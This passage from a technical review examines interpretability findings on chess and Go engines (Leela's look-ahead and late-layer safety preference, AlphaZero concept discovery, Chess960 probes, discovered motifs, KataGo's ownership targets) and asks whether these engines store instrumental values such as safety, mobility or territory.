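where h_y is the network's list of numbers for square y, h_f is the list for the square where the first move lands, and the probe learns U, V and c. The square with the highest score is the prediction. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

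In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies. Probe accuracy falls with distance and is low at the seventh ply, though still better than on a random network. L12H12 also carries information back from these later moves. It matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines without a mate, another head, L12H17, contributes more.

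Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines with each other, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Cruz writes that the results cannot separate "true planning" from "sophisticated pattern matching", so Leela may not plan as a search program does. It may instead have learned many patterns several moves long, including one in which a knight sacrifice opens a file for a rook. The difference matters less for the question about stored values, because in both cases the output depends on a particular future move in a particular position, whereas a general bonus for active pieces does not.

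The choice of puzzles is a more serious limit. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. All the effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. It is therefore still unclear how much Leela looks ahead in quiet positions, where mobility and space should matter most.

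### Solutions that disappear in the late layers

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to study how the choice of move develops from layer to layer. To find out what the network would play after layer k, they ran it normally up to that point and set everything that later layers would add to zero. They kept the steps that rescale the activations, because the policy head needs values of a certain magnitude. The policy head then turned the result into probabilities for all legal moves.

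The 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. Sandmann and colleagues played the moves from each layer against each other in a tournament, and ratings rose from 351 for the input to 2268 for the full network. They rose only from 993 to 1117 between layers 5 and 11. The last layer added about 600 points, so it makes the moves much better on average.

In some puzzles, however, the network ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles forgotten. They selected difficult puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the first had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice,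 meaning the player's material drops below its starting level at some point. In 68.3 per cent, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

In one example, Black can force mate by sacrificing the queen on b1. White takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on a1. The probabilities of the sacrifice and of a quiet b-pawn advance change as follows.

| Layer | Queen sacrifice | Pawn to b5 |
|---|---|---|
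| 8 | 27.7% | 26.6% |
| 11 | 40.5% | 35.8% |
| 12 | 41.8% | 33.6% |
| 13 | 57.0% | 8.9% |
| Final | 36.0% | 36.1% |

The pawn move leads the sacrifice by a tenth of a percentage point but loses the game. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after each move, its value head estimated Black's chance of winning at 99.3 per cent after the sacrifice and 0.2 per cent after the pawn move.

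A failure of look-ahead could explain the forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on them. A probe still identified the follow-up move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. Patching the follow-up square had an unusually large effect in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could test.

In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the winning move ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the single weight in head L12H12 displaced that move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, while cutting all the other weights in the head displaced it in only 9.8 per cent. In at least some of these puzzles, then, the network reaches the right move by look-ahead and drops it afterwards.

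In 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, or 44 per cent, the winning move still led at layer 13 and lost its lead in the last layer. In the others, it had already fallen behind. The definition counts a lead at any intermediate layer, so in some forgotten puzzles the move may have led only briefly, by chance. The queen sacrifice, which led from layer 8 to layer 13, is a clearer example than many of the others will be. Forgetting also appeared in four other Leela networks of various sizes, so it doesn't depend on one set of weights.

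### What each layer favours

To describe the change in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used the same Stockfish 8 terms as the AlphaZero study. Instead of probing the activations for a term, they measured how much the moves favoured by each layer would change it. For a term c, a position s and a layer k, the concept preference is

Δc_k = Σ π_k(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

where π_k(m) is the probability that layer k gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. This is the average change in the term if the program drew its move at random from the layer's probabilities.

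Suppose a position has three legal moves, with the invented values below. Changes are in hundredths of a pawn from the player's point of view, so a positive change in opposing threats means the opponent has fewer threats.

| Move | Change in opposing threats | Change in mobility | Probability, middle layer | Probability, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice | −60 | −20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
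| Quiet pawn move | +10 | +5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rook move | 0 | +10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For opposing threats, the middle layer's preference is 0.6 × (−60) + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = −33, and the final layer's is 0.2 × (−60) + 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = −5. The preference for reducing threats has risen by 28. The preference for mobility has also risen, from −9.5 to +0.5, because the sacrifice happens to reduce mobility as well. The two layers could differ in this way even if the network never computed a mobility score, so concept preference describes what a layer chooses but doesn't explain why.

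Sandmann and colleagues calculated these preferences on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onwards, the preference shifts steadily towards the safety of the player's own king and fewer threats from the opponent. Because the shift appears in ordinary positions, it can't be a by-product of selecting puzzles that the network gets wrong.

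Material, mobility and space are among the 93 terms in the analysis. Sandmann and colleagues plot all the terms in an appendix but single out only the safety-related ones in their text. They describe smooth late trends for most terms and say that some need more chess expertise to interpret. They also warn against comparing the sizes of different terms, since many are zero in a large share of positions. The results therefore don't clearly show a late shift towards mobility or space comparable to the shift towards safety.

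Measuring material directly after a move can make a sacrifice look like a gain. When the queen captures on b1, Black's material goes up, and the loss appears only when White recaptures. A layer that favoured sacrifices of this kind would therefore seem to favour winning material. Stockfish's threats term includes pieces left open to capture, so it can reflect the danger to the queen immediately. This may be partly why threats were the most useful term in the next experiment.

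### Steering away from safety

A shift in preference that coincides with lost solutions might not cause them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this with activation steering. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that term, and averaged the answer over ordinary game positions. This gave them a direction v of length 1. They then changed the activations h of every square to

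h + α · n · v

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the network away from the term.

The best setting, α = −0.5 for opposing threats at layer 13, made the network less inclined to reduce those threats. It raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting.

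Choosing the best of many settings can make an effect look larger than it is, so Sandmann and colleagues chose each setting on half of the general puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits. When they chose the term, layer and strength together, the best setting used a safety-related term in every split, and opposing threats at layer 13 in 180 of them. The improvement was far larger than the average for 50 random directions tested in the same way.

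This is good evidence that something in the direction for opposing threats helps to suppress the winning moves, but it is less clear whether that something is a preference for safe play. The intervention is large: with α at −0.5, the added vector is half as long as an average activation. The steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles for which no layer had originally found the solution, so steering does more than restore moves that the network had found and then dropped. A general push towards forcing moves would have similar results, because the solutions to puzzles are usually forcing moves.

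In 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. To address this objection, Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 terms separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates in the same position. Material separates captures almost perfectly, so steering along the material direction could amount to encouraging or discouraging captures. Steering along terms that separate these types of move well tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

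Three of the four safety-related terms still worked better than this relationship predicts, and opposing threats exceeded the prediction by more than any other term. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, was only slightly above the prediction and helped only in the last layers. The evidence that threats have an effect beyond a preference for quiet moves is therefore stronger than the evidence that king safety does.

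A further result supports the idea that the preference for safe play suppresses solutions late in the network. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1 per cent, almost as much as the best late setting. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, the middle layers behaved much as before and about three quarters of the winning move's gain appeared in the final layer, so even this early steering worked mostly by weakening the late override.

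### What the search would have chosen

The policy head trains on search results, so the training target would be at fault if searches from these positions also favoured quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have trained the network to play the winning move.

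Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a general expectation that suits ordinary games but that the network also applies to positions where it is wrong. Suppose that the network cannot fully distinguish ten similar positions. In one of them the search gives a certain sacrifice 93 per cent of its visits, and in the other nine it gives the sacrifice 2 per cent. If the network has to give one answer for all ten, the average, about 11 per cent, minimises the training loss. That is a sensible estimate across the ten positions, but it is far too low for the one where the search favours the sacrifice. Look-ahead helps to identify that position, but its contribution has to outweigh a stored expectation that is right nine times out of ten.

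The late layers may also be correcting mistakes in the look-ahead. A sacrifice that works for three plies often fails on the fifth, and Leela's look-ahead weakens with distance. A network that discounted short calculations in favour of solid moves would miss some brilliant wins but avoid many blunders. This would fit the last layer's gain of 600 rating points, and some of the 129 puzzles lost through steering may be wins missed in this way. This explanation could be tested by collecting positions where layer 13 favours an unsound sacrifice and counting how often the final layer removes it.

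In normal use, search corrects most of the errors. Leela plays the winning move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight nodes (positions in its search tree), 92.0 per cent with 128 nodes and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. Search succeeds because the value head usually rates the position as winning once the sacrifice has been played. Its average estimate of the player's winning chance in these puzzles rises from 21.6 per cent before the first move to 75.6 per cent after the correct one.

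The value head's estimate before the move is low, at 21.6 per cent, because the value head trains on self-play. It therefore estimates the result of play in Leela's own style, which includes the tendency to miss such sacrifices. The average winning chance after every legal move, weighted by the probability the policy head gives each move, is similar, at 23.0 per cent. AlphaZero's value output may also reflect its own style of play. Part of the weight it puts on mobility could reflect how well AlphaZero handles mobile positions, as well as how good those positions are in themselves.

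### Safety as a stored value

Of the engine preferences covered so far, Leela's preference for safety comes closest to a compiled instrumental valuation. It passes the intervention test, since changing the activations in a direction tied to opposing threats changes the moves, while changing them in random directions has much less effect. It also shows a form of persistence, because the network keeps choosing safe moves in positions where they throw away a win, even though it has computed the winning alternative. Shannon's mobility coefficient causes the same kind of error when it leads a program into stalemate.

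However, this persistence doesn't show that Leela values safety independently of winning. The preference was probably useful in most training positions, and the puzzles come from the small minority where it does harm. One would expect training on averages to produce a rule of thumb that stays the same in the exceptions. The evidence for a separate goal would be stronger if the preference survived further training on positions where it regularly loses, but Sandmann and colleagues did not retrain the network.

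They also acknowledge that they do not know how the network implements the preference. They ran the steering experiments on only one network, although other networks forget puzzles too. Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and they describe the position just after a move. "Safety" is the researchers' label for a group of terms about threats and kings.

Safety is also different from mobility or control. A player behind a blocked wall of pawns can be safe with few options, and a player with many options can have an exposed king. Safety and mobility often go together when a player chooses not to sacrifice a piece, because a piece that stays on the board keeps its moves. But a network that avoids loose pieces is protecting what it has, which is different from seeking more mobility.

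The same methods could test mobility directly. Researchers would need positions where the winning move leaves the player's pieces cramped and a more active move fails. They could then check whether a middle layer selects the winning move, a late layer replaces it with the active one, and steering against mobility restores the winning move.

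## Where engine concepts depart from human ones

Most measurements so far depend on definitions that people wrote. Probes for mobility in AlphaZero and steering directions that make Leela respond less to threats both use definitions from Stockfish's source code. McGrath and colleagues found strong correspondences between such concepts and AlphaZero's activations. But a network could track something that only overlaps with mobility, such as the number of squares on which a piece would be useful, rather than the number it can reach.

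### Concepts taken from AlphaZero's own choices

One way around this problem is to start from what AlphaZero prefers and name it later, if at all. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published a revised account in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

From a given position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a line of play that it likes best and other lines that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t plies of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t plies of a rejected one. Schut and colleagues look for a vector v that solves this problem:

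minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

subject to v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The product v · z multiplies each activation by the matching weight in v and adds up the results. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (3, 1, 5) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 5) in the rejected one. A vector with a weight on the first activation and zeros elsewhere would satisfy the condition. The minimisation favours vectors like this, with few nonzero weights, because a concept is supposed to be a compact unit of knowledge. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off one or more plies later add further conditions, which make an accidental match less likely.

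Schut and colleagues assume that every plan serves the same final aim, a win or a draw, and has its own "instrumental goals", such as capturing a certain piece or controlling more of the board. This assumption shaped their method, so the method's success is weak evidence for the assumption. A direction that only tracked the expected result could also satisfy many of the method's inequalities, because the search chooses the line with the better expected result.

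Most of the vectors found this way are useless, and two filters remove them. The first, teachability, tests whether a student network can learn the concept. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are positions whose best line fits the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in these positions. They trained it to match the full version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped the student more than training on unrelated positions did. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

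The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct its vector better than the grandmasters' directions could. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived.

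They had chosen which layers to search with a related measurement, using 17,184 positions to count how many independent directions the activations of each set filled. AlphaZero's games filled more directions than human games in layer 19, the last of the main trunk, and in layer 23, which belongs to the policy head. Stockfish's concepts fit poorly in these same late layers. At the input, human games filled more directions, so a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games doesn't explain the difference. However, the filter compares only games, and a grandmaster might understand a plan but hardly ever play it.

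### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the same concepts, with no verbal explanation, and finally they solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
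| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each was given only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so one more correct answer raises a score by six to eight percentage points. That is the fourth player's entire gain. All four were also taught the concepts, so nobody measured how much a grandmaster would improve from practice alone, or from learning to expect odd-looking answers. The result is fairly good evidence that the concepts can be learned, but weaker evidence that each vector represents one idea.

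The concepts were harder to name than to teach. In one prototype position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to regroup, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The queen's retreat could not have been predicted from mobility or space. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

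### Giving up material

Schut and colleagues compare AlphaZero's plans with human ones and observe that it places "less importance on the material value" of pieces. Their examples include a line with a queen sacrifice and a position in which a space advantage makes up for a missing pawn. They base this judgement on reading positions, and no one has quantified it. It is compatible with the finding that AlphaZero's values for the knight, bishop, rook and queen settle near 3, 3, 5 and 9, because those numbers are ratios to the value of a pawn. An engine could keep the same ratios while giving less weight to all material relative to activity.

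A game from AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish 8 shows how large the difference can be. After 18 moves, AlphaZero, playing White, is a pawn down, and Black's king is attacking its knight on h6. AlphaZero plays a rook to e1 instead of rescuing the knight, and the king takes the knight. The pieces then stand as follows.

| | White (to move) | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King and queen | Kg1, Qa4 | Kh6, Qd6 |
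| Rooks | a1, e1 | a8, f8 |
| Bishops and knights | Bc1, Bg2 | Bc8, Be7, Nb8 |
| Pawns | a2, c3, f2, g3, h2 | a7, b6, c6, f7, g5, h7 |

Shannon's formula gives White −3 for the knight, −1 for the pawn and −1 for two isolated pawns. White has 47 legal moves and Black would have 41 if it were Black's turn, and this difference adds 0.6. The total is −4.4, which is normally a lost position for White.

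The count of legal moves doesn't reflect most of White's compensation. Black's queen accounts for 17 of the 41 moves, while the rook on a8 has none and the knight on b8 has only two. The pawn on g5 can't move because it shields the king from the bishop on c1, and White attacks it on the next move with pawn to h4. Black never solved these problems. The knight stayed on b8 until move 36, and the rook was still on a8 when AlphaZero captured it on move 39 and went on to win.

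In return for the knight, White restricted particular pieces at a time when Black's king needed them. Stockfish's mobility tables come closer to measuring this than Shannon's flat 0.1 does, because an extra square adds much more to the score when a bishop has almost none than when it already has many, but the tables don't account for where the enemy king is. AlphaZero searched before each move, so the game doesn't show a stored valuation working alone. However, White regained the material about twenty moves later, which is probably too far ahead for the search to have seen, so the value network must have rated such positions well without a calculation that reached the recovery of the material.

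### Concepts when the back rank is shuffled

If a network has learned general valuations, they should still apply when the starting position changes. Chess960 can test this because it shuffles the pieces' starting places, but open files and strong squares still matter.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used Chess960 to test a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without search. The network is rated about 2750 in standard chess but plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. The test covered six concepts, which did not include material or mobility; the closest to mobility was the use of open files and diagonals. The standard positions came from a suite of 1,500 that experts had already labelled by theme. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions from games, 40 for each concept.

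The next table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe. The probe was trained on standard chess in both columns.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
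| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

This probe's accuracy depends more on the layer than on the variant. In layers 2 to 5 of the 18, it is right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time for the clearer concepts. By layer 15, accuracy has generally fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, which may be little better than guessing for a yes-or-no judgement.

The study concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not grasp the principles. This conclusion seems too strong. The summary gives a fall of 10 to 20 per cent in Chess960, but in the results accuracy falls by about 1 to 12 percentage points across all three kinds of probe, and most of the accuracy above chance remains. Some of the loss may also come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did worse still, but they had just 40 training examples of each concept.

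Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer of the same size and measured its moves rather than its activations. The network learned from about 528 million positions labelled with Stockfish's preferred move, and nothing restricted it to legal moves. It chose legal moves in every standard test position and in 96.5 per cent of Chess960 starting positions.

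Move quality held up less well in Chess960. The network picked Stockfish's first choice in 56.3 per cent of ordinary test positions and in 22.7 per cent of Chess960 starting positions. Part of the gap arises because a starting position offers many moves of nearly equal value. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8 per cent of the time. In full games of Chess960, the network adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than engines that search.

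The gap between making legal moves and making good ones was widest on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and several rooks. There, 90.2 per cent of the network's moves were legal, but only 13.8 per cent were among Stockfish's top ten. So knowledge of how pieces move can carry over to positions where judgement of good moves does not. A mobility probe could succeed on such boards by reading only the knowledge of how pieces move.

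The two studies suggest that the network has learned something more general than a list of familiar positions, but that its judgements are tuned to the positions that ordinary games produce. Neither transformer is a good model of how AlphaZero acquired its values, since both learned to imitate Stockfish rather than to win games of their own.

### Short rules that generalise

Researchers can also find out which human terms fit an engine's judgements by looking for rules that predict those judgements. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, did this with a method called BinProp. A language model writes a short program that returns true or false depending on whether a position has some feature, called a motif. BinProp keeps the motif if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't largely duplicate an earlier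 motif. It makes 100 such attempts.

BinProp explains a move by picking motifs that tend to hold after the engine's choice but not after a weaker alternative. Its explanation of a knight move to e4 in a 1980 Anatoly Karpov game combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure. The comparison was with an earlier system that generates commentary from 21 concept probes of Leela's network. That system's commentary on the move mentioned the knight's position in the centre.

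Press and Golubev tested the motifs on 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and the alternative loses it. Stockfish played on from both moves to produce three groups of later positions:

- those in which the advantage is still there
- those that follow the weaker move
- "nearby negatives", which begin with the good move but lose the advantage through a later mistake.

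The language model receives four positions from each of the first two groups. The motif is then tested on eight unseen positions from each of the three groups, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies. Accuracies of 7/8, 6/8 and 2/8 give a score of 0.25. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but it scores zero if the pawn is still there in all the nearby negatives.

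BinProp's best average was 0.296, with Anthropic's Fable 5 as the language model. The commentary based on probes scored 0.051, and asking Fable 5 directly scored 0.031. These scores are not the share of moves explained. A rule that answered at random for each position would average about 0.35, because with eight positions in each group it would seldom fail any group completely. Real motifs often fail a whole group, since positions from the same line resemble each other. The score is therefore better for ranking methods than for judging their absolute success. Its use for ranking has some support, because when Press and Golubev built simple evaluation functions from sets of motifs, the functions built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which line was better.

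The comparison also puts the probes at somewhat of a disadvantage. Fable 5 had to turn the commentary into code, and commentary scored zero if it yielded no working function that passed two checks. Fifteen titled players, who didn't know which method had produced each explanation, preferred BinProp's explanations to those from direct prompting in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so the preference could be due to chance.

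The motif of being ahead in material occurs in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones, a gap of 56 points. The gap for having more legal moves than the opponent is 14.7 points. The choice of positions widens the material gap, because "winning" meant an advantage of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, which is often just an extra pawn or two. When material is level, a clear lead in mobility gives a gap of 9 points. Mobility is therefore a weak predictor of Stockfish's evaluation.

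### Summaries or labels

These findings may mean that "material" and "mobility" are coarse summaries of a finer valuation. In that case, the network stores something like the worth of a piece's options, adjusted for where the kings are and which pieces can join in, and counting the squares a piece can reach gives a rough version of that worth. The findings may instead mean that the terms are labels people attach to the network's choices afterwards, and that nothing inside the network corresponds to them.

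For material, the first reading is more convincing. Fitting AlphaZero's output with piece counts alone gives sensible piece values, and material keeps its weight in the regressions when other terms are included. The sacrifices don't contradict this, since a player can value a knight at three pawns and still give it up for something worth more.

Some evidence suggests that other concepts can also be described in more detail. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's computation into many small features and interprets each by the squares on which it is most active. It then checks these interpretations against explicit rules by measuring how often a feature is active when the rule holds and how often the rule holds when the feature is active. If a refined rule for useful mobility matched one of these features much better than Stockfish's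 mobility count does, the count would look like a summary of that feature.

The success of the discovered motifs supports the first reading less than it might seem to. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, and BinProp never examines the network. Different sets of motifs also fit the same judgements about equally well. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs, while most of those from Opus 5, another Anthropic model, concern a single idea. The two sets scored 0.296 and 0.291, so the fit can't show that the engine itself uses either one.

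It remains unclear whether engines value mobility in general or only when it serves a specific purpose, and the answer affects what we could infer from an engine's preference for it. A network that rewarded every additional square its pieces could reach would have a small stored preference for options as such. AlphaZero's knight sacrifice fits a narrower valuation, in which Black's lack of moves matters because the immobile pieces are the ones that could have defended the king. The network could still store this narrower valuation as a means to winning, but it would be tied much more closely to winning at chess than a general preference for freedom of action.

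## Territory and control in Go networks

In chess, mobility is only a means to checkmate, whereas in Go the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go engine that values control may therefore have learned only how the game is won. But the margin of victory doesn't matter under the rules, so an engine that values control only as a way to win should put almost no value on extra points once it is safely ahead.

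### Stones, liberties and eyes

Players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes all its stones.

Players therefore have to judge which groups of stones will survive. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains the usual criterion in terms of eyes, which are empty spaces enclosed by a group. If a group has one eye, the opponent can fill every liberty outside it, then play into the eye and capture the whole group. If it has two separate eyes, the group is alive because the opponent can't play in either one, where a stone would have no liberties. A group that can no longer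 make two eyes is usually dead, even if its stones are still on the board.

At the end of a Go game, each intersection that a player occupies or surrounds scores one point, and the player who moved second gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. The surrounded empty points are called territory. Players use the word "influence" for the effect of stones that are likely to help them control an area later. For example, a wall of stones facing an open area surrounds nothing yet, but it helps its owner in later fights there.

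Go has no piece values because all stones are alike. What a stone is worth depends on where it stands and on the stones around it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, measured this dependence in the value network of KataGo, a strong open-source engine. For two stones a and b, their measure is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

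where v is the log-odds that the network gives White of winning when only those stones remain and the rest of the board stays the same. Suppose v is 0 with neither stone, 0.1 with either one alone and 1.0 with both. The interaction is then 0.8, so most of the value belongs to the pair. Zhou and colleagues extended the formula to larger sets and applied it to ten stones at a time. Most possible combinations had a negligible effect, but those that mattered typically involved many stones.

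The method probably overstates this complexity. KataGo trains on positions with similar numbers of black and white stones, and Zhou and colleagues found that its estimates shift when one colour has far more stones than the other. Even so, their results contain nothing like the values of 3, 3, 5 and 9 that AlphaZero's network yields for knights, bishops, rooks and queens in chess.

Raw mobility is also uninformative in Go. After 100 stones without a capture, 261 of the board's 361 points are empty, and nearly all are legal moves for both players. Shannon's mobility term, which adds 0.1 for each extra legal move, would therefore stay close to zero all game. A player may legally place a stone deep inside enemy territory, but it will usually die there. Liberties are a better counterpart to a chess piece's mobility, since they measure how much room a chain has before the opponent can capture it.

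### What KataGo learns to predict

AlphaZero learns the value of positions from a single result per game. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the result does not indicate which corner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents Wu's engine KataGo, whose network receives more detailed feedback. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play from random moves, but its network also predicts the final score and who will control each point at the end of the game, a forecast called an ownership map.

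Training adds a penalty for errors in the ownership map:

ownership loss = −(1.5 / b²) Σ o(l, p) · ln ô(l, p)

The sum covers every point l and both players p on a board of width b. The true value o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it, while ô is the network's prediction. Dividing by b² averages the error over the board, so the average error per point has a weight of 1.5, the same as the error in predicting the result.

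Two further penalties apply to the score:

exact-score loss = −0.02 Σ p(x) · ln p̂(x)

near-miss loss = 0.02 Σ [P(x) − P̂(x)]²

Here p(x) is 1 for the actual score difference and 0 for all others, p̂(x) is the forecast probability, and P and P̂ are the total probabilities of scores below x. Suppose Black wins by 5.5 points. A forecast that puts all its probability on 7.5 is off by two steps and has a near-miss loss of 0.04. One that puts it all on 45.5 is off by 40 steps and has a near-miss loss of 0.8. The exact-score loss is the same for both.

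To test the benefit of the ownership and score targets, Wu trained a version of the program without them for about two days. With the same amount of computation, this version reached a rating of 1139 and the full program reached 1329. The full program would be expected to score about 75 per cent against the reduced version at those ratings. The reduced version needed 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach 1139. Wu removed six components in turn, and removing these targets had the largest effect, though the test doesn't separate the effect of ownership from that of score.

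The improvement lasted to the end of these runs, when the network played at about professional level. Wu's explanation is that an ownership error shows which part of the board the network misjudged, so the network needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

An accurate ownership map in KataGo is poor evidence that engines discover the value of control for themselves, because Wu made control a training target and the program received the correct answer for every point after every game. The target is also who owns each point at the end of the game, not how desirable it is to own that point. A network could therefore predict ownership perfectly without rating positions higher when it owns more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo does not use its ownership predictions to choose moves. Learning to predict ownership helps KataGo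 indirectly, by shaping the layers that the policy and value heads also use.

### Points that no longer matter

The value networks of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero were trained only on the result of each game. Go players noticed that AlphaGo gave away points when it was winning. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about how people can beat Go engines, describes the "small, somewhat slack moves" that AlphaGo played when far ahead. This is a player's observation, not a measurement, but one would expect it from a program that values territory only as a means of winning.

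If the final margin follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, one extra point in an even game raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points. For a player 30 points ahead, the chance is already 99.9 per cent, and an extra point adds about 0.04 percentage points.

Giving up points can even improve the chance of winning. A player who is 20 points ahead under the same uncertainty wins 97.7 per cent of the time. If a solid move gives up five points of territory but halves the uncertainty by settling a dangerous fight, the chance of winning rises to 99.9 per cent. A program that maximises its winning chance will therefore play the solid move.

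Some slack moves probably have a simpler cause. When all reasonable moves win, their estimated values are almost equal, so the program has little basis for choosing the one that gains the most points. The Hex program likewise filled useless cells in won positions.

KataGo's search does reward points. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for games in which one player starts with extra stones. He therefore added a second term to the value of a result:

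±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the final score difference, x₀ is the score the network predicts before the search starts, b is the board width, and c is a constant that Wu lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 during training. On a full-sized board, finishing ten points above the prediction adds about 0.12. Turning a loss into a win adds 2, so those ten points add as much as a rise of about six percentage points in winning probability. If KataGo keeps defending its territory in a won game, this term may be the reason, so that behaviour is weak evidence of what a program would learn from results alone.

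AlphaGo's slack moves are evidence against a strong preference for territory for its own sake. They don't show whether the network works out how useful territory is in each position or has a stored value for it. A network could store an estimate of each side's territory and compress the difference, as the tanh function does, so that further points hardly affect the output once one side is well ahead. That network would play the same slack moves. Shannon's mobility term is not compressed in this way.

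### Go terms in networks without ownership targets

Networks that were never trained to predict ownership are a better place to look for concepts that arise without a specific target. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) examined two of them. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did.

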